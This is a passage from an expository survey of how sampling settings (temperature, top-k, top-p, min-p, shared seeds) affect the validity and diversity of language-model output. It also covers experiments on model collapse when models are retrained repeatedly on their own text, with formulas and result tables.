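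Only the order of the next tokens is therefore guaranteed to stay the same. The reversals come from how the paths branch and are unrelated to which answers people want, so they can't reliably recover missing answers. How much temperature and top-p can help in practice depends on where acceptable tokens fall in the next-token distribution.

### Valid tokens below invalid ones

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies that question in 14 language models. The paper calls a token valid if it can be continued into an acceptable answer. A model has good order calibration if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. A well-placed cutoff could then keep all the valid tokens and only those.

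Models often rank bad next tokens above good ones. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a story that began with "In". The fragment "eeded", at rank 208, produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the word "cartoons", at about rank 42,000, led to a story that received full marks. Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the tokens above some rank and drop the rest, so any setting that allows "cartoons" also allows "eeded".

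To measure the problem, the researchers built trees of possible continuations. Starting from a random point in an answer to an open-ended request, they took every tenth token among the 1,000 most likely. They did the same at the next two positions, which gave a million branches (100³). The model completed each branch by always choosing the most likely next token, and a judge model graded the finished text for grammar, sense and overall quality. A token counted as valid if at least one branch through it passed.

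They then tried every cutoff at every point in the tree. For each one they recorded its precision, the share of kept tokens that were valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remained reachable. Even the best cutoffs sacrificed some precision or some recall, and the trade-off worsened at each further position. Larger models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families did slightly better overall, but with precision held at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. That comparison averaged only three positions and requests, so small differences between models mean little.

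Errors by the judge could account for some of the apparent disorder. In a check on 100 texts, its labels matched human labels 80.9 per cent of the time. If one label in five is wrong at random, even a perfectly ordered list will look mixed, with a fifth of its invalid tail marked valid. How the branches are completed seems to matter less, since ten random completions per token gave nearly the same curves.

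Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested whether the excluded tokens lead to different answers. For the experiment, they built an oracle filter that allows only tokens already labelled valid, and applied it to the first two tokens of each answer. For the ordinary rules, they searched many temperatures and cutoffs and reported the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Rule | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
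|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle's lead suggests that good, distinct answers can begin with tokens that ordinary cutoffs exclude. The evidence is modest because the reported spreads for embedding diversity are between 0.11 and 0.15 and overlap heavily. The oracle also drew evenly from 1,000 valid first tokens, so some of its advantage may come from equal weighting rather than from removing invalid tokens.

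### Why small losses multiply

A sampler with a cutoff can produce an answer only if the cutoff keeps every token in it. If a rule keeps 95 per cent of the valid continuations at each of 50 positions, it keeps 0.95^50 of the valid answers, or 7.7 per cent. Precision, the share of kept continuations that are valid, also multiplies across positions, so the rule must keep very few invalid tokens at each position for most long answers to be valid.

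Banayeeanzade and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that an answer has m hard positions, where a cutoff with precision of at least e^(−η) must have recall of at most e^(−ρ). If at least a share 1 − δ of the finished answers must be valid, then:

recall over whole answers ≤ exp(−ρ × [m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η])

The term in square brackets is set to zero if it is negative. It subtracts the number of hard positions where the rule can be lax. For example, suppose there are 50 hard positions where 99 per cent precision excludes at least 10 per cent of the valid continuations, and 90 per cent of answers must be valid. The rule can then be lax at no more than ten positions, and at most 1.6 per cent of the valid answers stay reachable.

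The theorem assumes that the sampler draws with equal probability from the tokens it keeps, which ordinary samplers do not. Sampling at T = 1 without a cutoff can produce every valid answer, and most of the answers it produces may still be valid because each bad token is so unlikely. But the good tokens in the tail are just as unlikely, so they are rarely sampled.

### Too much probability at the head

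Even if a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, it may divide probability among the valid tokens very unevenly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say a model has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. Suppose a user asks for two random digits that add up to at most 3. A first digit of 0 leaves four valid answers and a first digit of 3 leaves one, so 0 should be four times as likely as 3.

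They measure diversity as e^H / |V|, where H is the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the model's valid answers and |V| is the number of valid answers that exist. This ratio equals 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. That standard suits a request for random digits but is less suitable for a request for a typical first name, because a model that reproduced the real frequencies of names would score below 1.

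A second theorem shows how uneven probabilities limit diversity even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It assumes that each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by a constant factor, so the token at rank i, counting from 0, has a probability proportional to exp(−λi/T). It also assumes that the number of valid tokens v at each position does not depend on earlier choices. The chance of an invalid token is then exp(−λv/T). Keeping that chance below ε requires probabilities to fall steeply with rank, and they then fall just as steeply among the valid tokens.

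With ten valid digits and ε = 0.01, the likeliest digit must be at least 63 times as likely as the tenth. The model then has at most 5.6 effective digits out of ten, a diversity of 0.56. Over ten such digits, the limit is 0.56 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.3 per cent. The general result, for an answer with b positions that offer at least two valid tokens, is:

if validity ≥ 1 − ε, then diversity ≤ exp(−b × c(ε))

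Here c(ε) is a positive number that approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0, so under a very strict validity requirement, each additional branching position halves the limit.

This result depends on the steady decline. A model that gave ten digits equal probability and everything else almost none would not face this trade-off. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted curves to real next-token distributions and found a head that declines roughly as the theorem assumes, followed by a long tail that declines much more slowly.

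A long tail is harmless at T = 1 but not at high temperatures. Suppose 20 valid tokens share 99 per cent of the probability equally and 50,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1 per cent equally. The invalid share rises to 7 per cent at T = 1.2, 39 per cent at T = 1.5 and 83 per cent at T = 2. Each invalid token is still far less likely than any valid one, but their combined share grows this large because there are 2,500 times as many of them.

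*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different simplified model, which assigns too little probability to some valid tokens at one position and some probability to invalid tokens at another. As the temperature rises, the model's coverage of the true distribution typically increases to a peak, then falls below its level at T = 1. Entropy keeps rising throughout, so a rise in entropy does not show that coverage is still improving.

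### Tasks with a known set of valid answers

Researchers can test these ideas without a judge by using short random tasks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for sequences of random digits, for which they could compute the exact probability of every valid answer at any temperature. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off between validity and diversity worsened as the sequences lengthened from two digits to four. For three digits, a few of the 1,000 possible sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature shifted some probability to the rare sequences, but even more to invalid outputs.

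The experiment added an oracle cutoff to separate problems of order from problems of shape. At each step, the cutoff received the number of valid tokens, but not their identities, and kept that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this cutoff achieved full validity and full diversity, so the valid tokens were already ranked above the invalid ones. The ordinary rules, which use a fixed count, a fixed sum of probabilities or a fixed ratio to the top token, fell short because they did not find where the valid tokens ended. With the cutoff in the right place, a high temperature can even out the probabilities of the valid tokens without letting invalid ones in.

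For unrestricted digits, the oracle cutoff often came close to the ideal point across four model families. When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, the cutoff fell well short of that point, which means some invalid digits ranked above valid ones. A program can check a sum exactly, so this evidence does not depend on a judge's opinion. However, the answers were short and artificial, so they do not show how common the problem is in essays or conversation.

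### Rules that use more than rank

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' theorem on cutoffs covers any rule that keeps the top of the ranking, however cleverly it chooses the cutoff. It does not cover rules that draw on other information. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive one for tasks such as programming, where a test can tell whether an answer is correct. They maximise the chance that at least one of several attempts passes, while requiring a minimum entropy and limiting how improbable the text may be. The best rule is:

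new probability ∝ (p × exp(ηV))^(1/T)

In this rule, p is the model's probability for a token, V scores how likely an answer that continues with that token is to pass, and η sets the weight given to V. The rule can rank a token with a low p and a high V above one with a higher p, which temperature alone cannot do. If the model's log-probability for whole answers already rises in step with correctness, V adds no information and the rule reduces to tempering whole answers, which ordinary temperature sampling can often approximate. Because V depends on text the model has not yet written, Papagiannis and colleagues estimate it by generating a short way ahead, which takes extra computation.

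Another approach compares complete answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes PoolDPP, which draws a pool of answers and then selects a small set from it. It favours sets whose members are likely under the model and far apart in an embedding space. It never selects two copies of the same text, whereas independent draws can produce duplicates at any temperature. However, PoolDPP can select only from its pool, and it measures quality by the model's own probability. A good answer to which the model assigns far too little probability is unlikely to enter the pool.

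## Experiments: language models trained repeatedly on their own text

Researchers test the theory by repeatedly training a real language model on its own text. They usually start with a pretrained model fine-tuned on human text, keep the dataset about the same size and run five to ten rounds. After each round, they measure how well the model predicts human text it has not seen, or how varied its own text is.

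The results depend heavily on the experiment's design. If every round restarts from the same pretrained weights, changes carry over only through the data, but if each model continues from its predecessor's weights, changes in the weights build up as well. The new text may replace the old training data or be added to it. Prompts also matter, because a model that continues human-written openings receives some human content in every round.

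### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the next training set. The model wrote them by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step instead of drawing tokens at random.

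The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut mean perplexity from 115 to 34. With no original data in later rounds, Shumailov and colleagues report a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Either way, later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than the model did before fine-tuning. When a random 10 per cent of the original data stayed in every training set, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

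The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models' output narrowed, with more text to which the original model assigned high probability. Errors also accumulated, producing more text that the original model would almost never have written. A penalty on repeated phrases made matters worse, doubling the perplexity.

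Because beam search favours probable text in every round, the experiment doesn't isolate the chance losses the theory describes. The prompts also came from the original articles each time, so the generated text always depended partly on those articles.

### Which parts of language disappear first

Perplexity gives little information about what a model has lost. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding as a decline in all three across generations.

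The cultural-evolution experiment by Guo and colleagues shows in more detail what is lost first. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations of 50,000 passages each, restarting from the base model every time, and tracked 50 types of sentence construction. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32 per cent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. The software that identified constructions was less accurate on rare ones, but they estimate that correcting for this would raise the 32 per cent to only about 39 per cent.

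Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("it was the quince that she wanted"), survived for 4.2 generations on average. Passives and comparatives lasted 6.1, and basic patterns such as subject–verb–object sentences lasted 8.7. One explanation is that language models handle grammar better than the purposes of speech. However, rarity may explain much of this order, because more frequent constructions tended to survive longer, with a correlation of 0.73.

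Irregular verb forms also gave way to regular ones. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" still appeared in 94 per cent of suitable contexts at the tenth. German and Turkish showed the same trend. Guo and colleagues also cite a fall in the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency drops with rank, as evidence of narrowing. This evidence is less convincing because a lower exponent normally means that the words still in use have more even frequencies.

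Their temperature sweep changed the speed of these losses. The table gives the LLaMA-2 results at generation ten, without any filter.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of constructions (bits) | 2.61 | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| Share of regular verb forms (0.62 at the start) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Compositionality (0.41 at the start) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A temperature of 1.0 preserved the most variety but did not stop the decline. The default top-p of 0.95 seems to have stayed on throughout, so this doesn't prove that unmodified sampling would fail too. The sweep also included no temperature above 1.

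### What a filter preserves

Guo and colleagues also tried discarding 30 per cent of the generated passages in each round. Discarding them at random made almost no difference, with construction entropy at 3.21 bits against 3.14 with no filter. They then had the larger LLaMA-2-13B score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent with one another and whether a summary kept its meaning. Keeping the best 70 per cent left entropy at 4.28 bits and compositionality at 0.48, above its starting value. Filtering with Flan-T5-XL, a judge from a different model family, gave nearly the same compositionality, so the effect does not depend on a judge related to the generator. Even with the filter, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced compositionality to 0.39.

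Filters worked less well on programs. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned code models in each round on 5,000 programs the models had written. They compared training loops with no review, with fixed checks such as whether the code compiles, and with review by the model itself. Their main experiments used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion weights, and they repeated the comparison on three other model families. In every loop, the model scored lower on programming tests at the end than at the start.

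If p(c) is the model's probability of writing program c and r(c) is the chance that the review accepts it, then:

share of c in the next training set ∝ p(c) × r(c)

A fixed check keeps rejecting bad programs even when the model writes more of them, but a model's judgement of its own code can change along with the code. Once the model accepts all its programs at the same rate, the acceptance rate r(c) cancels out and the loop behaves as if there were no review. In the clearest case, the model's approval of its programs rose while their correctness fell.

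Compilation checks kept the code runnable but could not ensure it was correct, since a wrong program can compile. The study's "human-style" reviews were also automatic rules, so the results provide little evidence of what careful human reviewers could achieve.

### Keeping the old data

Most of these loops discard each generation's training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this is unrealistic, because new text on the internet joins older text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and each successor started from new random weights.

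The error on held-out stories rose over the generations for every model and temperature tested when new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when new stories were added to all the earlier data. Adding stories also gave the models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's text. The error still rose, though more slowly, so the larger volume of data explains only part of the benefit of keeping old data.

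Their theory uses linear regression. Let w(t) be the fitted rule after t generations and e(t) the error that fresh noise adds to a fit on the new data alone. With replacement:

w(t) = w(t − 1) + e(t)

Each new error adds fully to the earlier ones. With accumulation, the new batch is only one of t equal batches. The other t − 1 batches together give the old rule w(t − 1), and the new batch gives w(t − 1) + e(t), so the average is:

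w(t) = w(t − 1) + e(t)/t

Dividing an error by t divides its average square by t². With n examples per generation, d input features and noise variance σ², the expected squared error is:

error = σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Under replacement, t appears instead of the sum. In the control with a growing synthetic dataset, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows slowly but without bound. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

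| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The same averaging protects variety in the counting loop. With 100 equally likely names and 1,000 new examples per generation, accumulating data leaves about 86 effective names no matter how long the loop runs, while replacing it each generation leaves 9.6 after 100 generations.

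Accumulation requires keeping the original data and every later batch, so the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. A developer with a fixed training budget would have to leave most of it out, and the bound doesn't cover that case. The "real" data in the language experiment was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The experiment therefore shows that accumulation preserves what was in the starting data, but it doesn't test whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

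Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation worked less well for images. It slowed the rise in error for a face generator but did not stop it, and the generator seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier experiment, with another architecture and much less data, in which image quality fell quickly despite accumulation. A later paper, *When Models Don't Collapse*, proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse under accumulation even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also proves that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast if the only condition is that the estimator is accurate with enough data.

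### How little real data can help

A 2026 article in *Physical Review Letters* attracted attention for an even stronger claim. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* announced that a single outside data point could prevent collapse. The 2025 preprint, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, shows what this means. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, and adds m outside examples to each round of self-generated data. The long-run probability of finding the model with parameters θ is then, without a prior:

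probability of θ ∝ exp(−2m × D(θ))

Here D(θ) measures how far the model's distribution is from the source of the outside examples. When the probabilities have a finite total, the model keeps changing instead of settling on a few outputs. The number of self-generated examples doesn't appear in the formula, so one outside example can prevent complete collapse even if it is a tiny fraction of the data.

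But a model can avoid complete collapse and still lose most of its variety. In the counting loop with 100 equally likely names, including one fresh real name in each generation leaves only about 2.9 effective names in the long run, whether each generation has 1,000 examples or 100,000. ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, also notes that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks.

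### Damage behind steady scores

A model's accuracy can stay nearly level while its next-token probabilities become more concentrated. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports a five-round experiment on Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers, starting from the previous round's weights. Its accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but the average entropy of its next-token probabilities fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

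Sumit and colleagues show that training on one's own text need not cause this. If the model samples an answer y from its own probabilities p(y), the average direction of the training update is:

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of weights raises a quantity fastest. Exact samples therefore push the weights in no particular direction on average, just as an item's expected share stays the same in the counting model. In their loop, most of the sharpening came from training on each answer twice, and top-p truncation caused the rest. With a single pass over exact samples, entropy went from 0.292 to 0.296 nats (units based on natural logarithms). That test had only one run, and five rounds are too few to rule out slow losses through chance. Still, repeated fitting may have caused some of the narrowing found in older experiments, since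 Shumailov and colleagues made five or ten passes over each dataset and Guo and colleagues made three.

When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with real reference answers, entropy rose by about 31 per cent per round and the model became underconfident. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training objective to reduce overconfidence, and one version ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. In six-stage loops on LLaMA and Gemma, performance still declined but stayed higher than with ordinary training. Sumit and colleagues found that the same objective kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy, although entropy still fell by about 17 per cent per round.

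Social bias can also grow in a loop. Proskurina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then on biographies it wrote itself. They tested whether the model could pick the right profession from two related ones, such as nurse and physician, and compared its success on men's and women's biographies. The results below come from two loops that carried the weights forward from one round to the next. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples.

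| | Perplexity | General knowledge test (%) | Gender gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human text | 16.07 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| Real openings, round 1 | 13.60 | 42.0 | 15.8 |
| Real openings, round 5 | 10.55 | 32.1 | 19.4 |
| Three examples, round 1 | 13.92 | 40.6 | 16.4 |
| Three examples, round 5 | 11.30 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before ordinary measures show serious damage. The first-round results support this, but by the fifth round the knowledge scores had fallen sharply. With three examples, the gender gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended close to where it started. The falling perplexity is not evidence against damage, because the team measured it on each round's own training data, and machine-written biographies may be easier to predict.

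### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues catalogued eight definitions of collapse, and whether these loops collapsed depends on which one is used. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require the error to keep getting notably worse and, in their theory, to grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues count any early loss of rare content as collapse. A face generator that stops drawing glasses while its error rises slowly could count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first. The Qwen3 loop lost most of its entropy with almost no change in accuracy, so it would count as collapse under a definition based on shrinking variety but not under one based on task performance.

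The term can cover opposite changes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list three separate phenomena: convergence on a few outputs, convergence on uniformly random outputs, and the growth of errors introduced by earlier models. A higher temperature might slow convergence on a few outputs but speed up convergence on random ones.

Average error barely changes when a model loses rare content, because it weights every token by how often it occurs. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens and its probability falls a thousandfold wherever it belongs. The average loss rises by only 0.000007 nats per token, too little to notice on a graph, yet the model will almost never write the word. The flat error curves for accumulated text therefore don't show that all of the rare content survived.

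### From small loops to large models

Small experiments are good at establishing causes because researchers can change one thing, such as the filter or the retention of old data, and keep the rest the same. They are less useful for predicting how fast large models will decline, since the speed depends on the share of real data, the number of examples for each context, the number of passes and how the model generates its data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that larger models are more prone to collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same broad pattern at every size they tested, but their largest language model had only 125 million parameters.

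Commercial training sets also differ from those in these experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably with human and machine-written text accumulating together. Text from many models, edited and selected by people, may preserve content that any one model would lose. But if the models have similar tendencies, their text may all lack the same content, and experiments that train a single model on its own output cannot test this.

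Filtering the generated text could reduce mode collapse or make it worse. A filter that runs generated programs against independent tests adds information that the generator lacks. A language model used to score essays may give higher scores to the same familiar phrasing that the generator tends to produce. If the filter removes unusual essays from every batch, a large training set does not prevent collapse.

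## Experiments: sampling settings used to write the training data

A training loop applies its sampling settings again in every generation, so a setting that barely changes one batch of text can have a large effect after several generations. In the temperature sweep by Guo, Wu and Yiu, lower temperatures sped up the loss of variety, but the results did not establish whether leaving the temperature unmodified or raising it would prevent that loss.

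### Repeated sharpening

An ideal learner would copy the probabilities behind its training text exactly, with no chance errors. If the previous model wrote that text at temperature T, the learner ends up with the old probabilities raised to the power 1/T and rescaled. It then writes at temperature T as well, so the next learner copies probabilities that two rounds of sampling have changed. After g generations:

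probability of token i ∝ p(i)^((1/T)^g)

At T = 0.9, the power after nine generations is about 2.6, equivalent to sampling the original model once at T = 0.39. The table follows two next-token choices through nine generations. The first is between two good tokens and starts at 60/40. The second is the earlier long-tail example, in which 20 good tokens share 99 per cent of the probability and 50,000 bad ones share the rest.

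| Temperature | Power after nine generations | The 60/40 choice becomes | Share of the bad tokens (1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24.8 | 99.996/0.004 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 74/26 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 60/40 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 54/46 | 93% |

A temperature above 1 causes the opposite error, because it produces extra bad tokens that the next model learns as part of the language. After one generation at T = 1.1, the share of bad tokens is only 3 per cent, which is easy to overlook.

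The writing and testing temperatures also multiply in practice, at least roughly. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, trained it on the unchecked solutions and tested it at several temperatures. When the training data was sampled without top-k or top-p, the product of the two temperatures accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the model's scores.

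Cutoffs behave differently from temperature when repeated over generations. For an ideal learner, top-k with k = 50 keeps only the 50 most likely tokens in the first generation and removes nothing afterwards, because the same 50 remain. Top-p can continue to remove tokens in later generations. From 100 equally likely names, top-p 0.9 keeps 90, then 81, then 41 by the ninth generation, and it stops only when nine names are left. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) calls the effect of such cutoffs tail cutting and that of a lower temperature tail narrowing.

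A fixed top-p also removes a larger share of a model's entropy as the model grows more confident. In the trivia loop that Sumit and colleagues ran on Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73 per cent of steps in the first round and at 90 per cent after five rounds. At those steps, top-p 0.95 left only that token to sample. The share of entropy that top-p removed rose from 19 to 36 per cent.

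Keeping all the old data slows repeated sharpening but does not stop it. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset that keeps every original example and adds each new output. It proves that a sufficiently accurate learner will almost always end with one dominant output if T is below 1. If T is above 1, some outputs nearly vanish and the rest become equally likely. Both results describe the distant future, and change slows as the dataset grows because each new example has less influence. Solving the paper's equation for the 60/40 choice at T = 0.9 shows that the dataset would have to grow more than 5,000-fold before the split reached 74/26, whereas a loop that replaces its data gets there in nine generations.

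### Six decoding methods over nine generations

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared six ways of generating the training text, using GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million. They fine-tuned each model on the human-written Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2, then cut the articles into blocks of 512 tokens. In each round, the current model generated the second half of every block from the first half, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations after the first model.

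Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and beam search are deterministic. The other four methods draw tokens at random: plain sampling at T = 1, sampling at T = 0.9, top-k with k = 50, and top-p 0.95.

The diversity score measures repetition within a document. It multiplies the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word runs that are distinct. The printed formula subtracts each share from 1, which would reward repetition, but the reported scores fit the description in words. The human articles scored 88.8. MAUVE compares a collection of machine-written texts with human ones in a language model's embedding space, and a higher score means a closer match. In the table, arrows run from the first model's score to the ninth generation's.

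| Method | GPT-2 perplexity (29 at the start) | GPT-2 diversity | GPT-2 MAUVE | SmolLM2 perplexity (13.4 at the start) | SmolLM2 diversity | SmolLM2 MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 90.2 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
| T = 0.9 | 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 | 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
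| Top-k 50 | 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 95.2 → 70.0 | 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 91.0 → 57.4 | 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 94.4 → 67.4 |
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 | 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did the most damage to the models' ability to predict human text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in the founding experiment, so their training loop was more damaging than one that samples at random.

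The result at T = 0.9 is more surprising. GPT-2's first batch at this setting came closer to the human diversity score than its first batch under any other method, but after nine rounds its output was the most repetitive of the four random methods. SmolLM2's diversity fell from 83 to 24 at the same setting. A developer who chose settings by inspecting only the first batch could therefore choose one that works poorly over repeated rounds of training.

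Top-k sampling lost less diversity than sampling at T = 0.9 in both models. This fits the ideal learner, for which top-k cuts the distribution only once, while temperature sharpens it in every round. However, two models are a small sample to generalise from.

### Repetition or nonsense

Plain sampling had opposite effects on the two models. SmolLM2's diversity stayed near 91 and its perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8, by far the best result in the comparison. GPT-2's diversity score rose to almost 100, but its similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7.

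GPT-2's text had become nonsense. Its score on a standard scale of reading ease fell from 41 to −10, compared with 50 for the human articles. Its diversity score improved and the overlap between its documents almost disappeared, because random words rarely repeat.

The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-2 puts more probability on unsuitable tokens. Even its first batch under plain sampling scored well above human text on diversity, while SmolLM2's scored close to it. The next GPT-2 model then learned from text with too many odd words and added more. A cutoff or a lower temperature reduces these errors, but it also removes good rare words and can lead to repetition.

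Drayson and colleagues distinguished the two failures by measuring the perplexity of later generations' writing under the first GPT-2, which was trained on human text. The loop they ran for this test included some human text. Under top-k, the writing became more predictable to the first model and its perplexity scores clustered more tightly, while under plain sampling the writing became less predictable and the scores spread out. Perplexity on human text rises in both cases, so it would not distinguish the failures on its own.

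No method was best on every measure. For GPT-2, T = 0.9 produced the most repetitive text of the random methods but also the lowest final perplexity. The experiment included no temperature above 1, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### Picking out the human text

The same team tested a remedy for loops in which human and machine-written text arrive mixed and unlabelled. They trained a detector on text from 27 language models. On new subject areas and text by GPT-4, which it had not seen in training, it ranked a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one about 94 per cent of the time. They then drew each training set from the mixed pool with these weights:

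weight of a text ∝ (1 − q)^7.5

Here q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the text. A text with q = 0.1 is over 80 times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.5. The draw allowed up to ten copies of each text and produced a training set 1.5 times the size of the pool.

In one test, humans had written a third of the text in the pool. Over nine generations, SmolLM2's diversity at T = 0.9 fell from 83 to 71 without the detector and to 80 with it. It had fallen to 24 in the loop with no human text, so most of the protection came from the human text, and the detector added less.

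When human and machine-written text were equally common, resampling gave slightly better results than training on the human text alone. Part of that gain may come from the extra copies. In two of the three mixtures, however, resampling lowered SmolLM2's MAUVE score at T = 0.9 by 10 to 13 per cent.

### One random seed for every request

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, show that a random seed can cause collapse when many requests share it and the loop reuses it in every generation, even though the seed doesn't change the token probabilities.

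The problem arises from how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws a token. For each token in the vocabulary, it generates a random number x from an exponential distribution and divides the token's probability by x. It then picks the token with the largest result, so a smaller x makes a token more likely to be picked. Over many draws, this method picks each token exactly in proportion to its probability.

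If a user sends a batch of requests with one seed, vLLM starts a separate random number generator for each request, but all of them start in the same state. Every request therefore gets the same value of x for the same token at the same position. For a token with probability p and a given x, the chance of winning is:

chance of winning = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose that a word has a probability of 5 per cent at the tenth position of many unrelated texts. If its shared x is 0.051, which is among the lowest 5 per cent of possible values, the word appears there in about 38 per cent of the texts. If x is 1, it appears there in almost none. Each text is a fair sample on its own, so no test on a single text can reveal the problem. In one batch of 800 texts generated by StableLM-2-1.6B, the word "in" appeared at one position 262 times, when about five were expected.

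Training turns these coincidences into a habit. It makes the winning words more probable, and when the next generation meets the same random numbers, they win again in even more texts. Liu and Han describe the growth with a simplified equation, in which f is the fraction of the gap that each round of training closes:

new p ≈ p + f × [exp(−x(1 − p)/p) − p]

With f = 0.5, the probability of the word in the example rises from 5 per cent to 21, 52 and then 74 per cent over three generations. If each generation has a new x instead, the average change is zero.

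The experiments used eight base models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings from Wikipedia articles at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. A filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model was trained on them. The researchers calculated the share of four-word runs that were unique across 800 texts. They compared four seed rules on two of the models, and the table gives the change from the base model to generation three.

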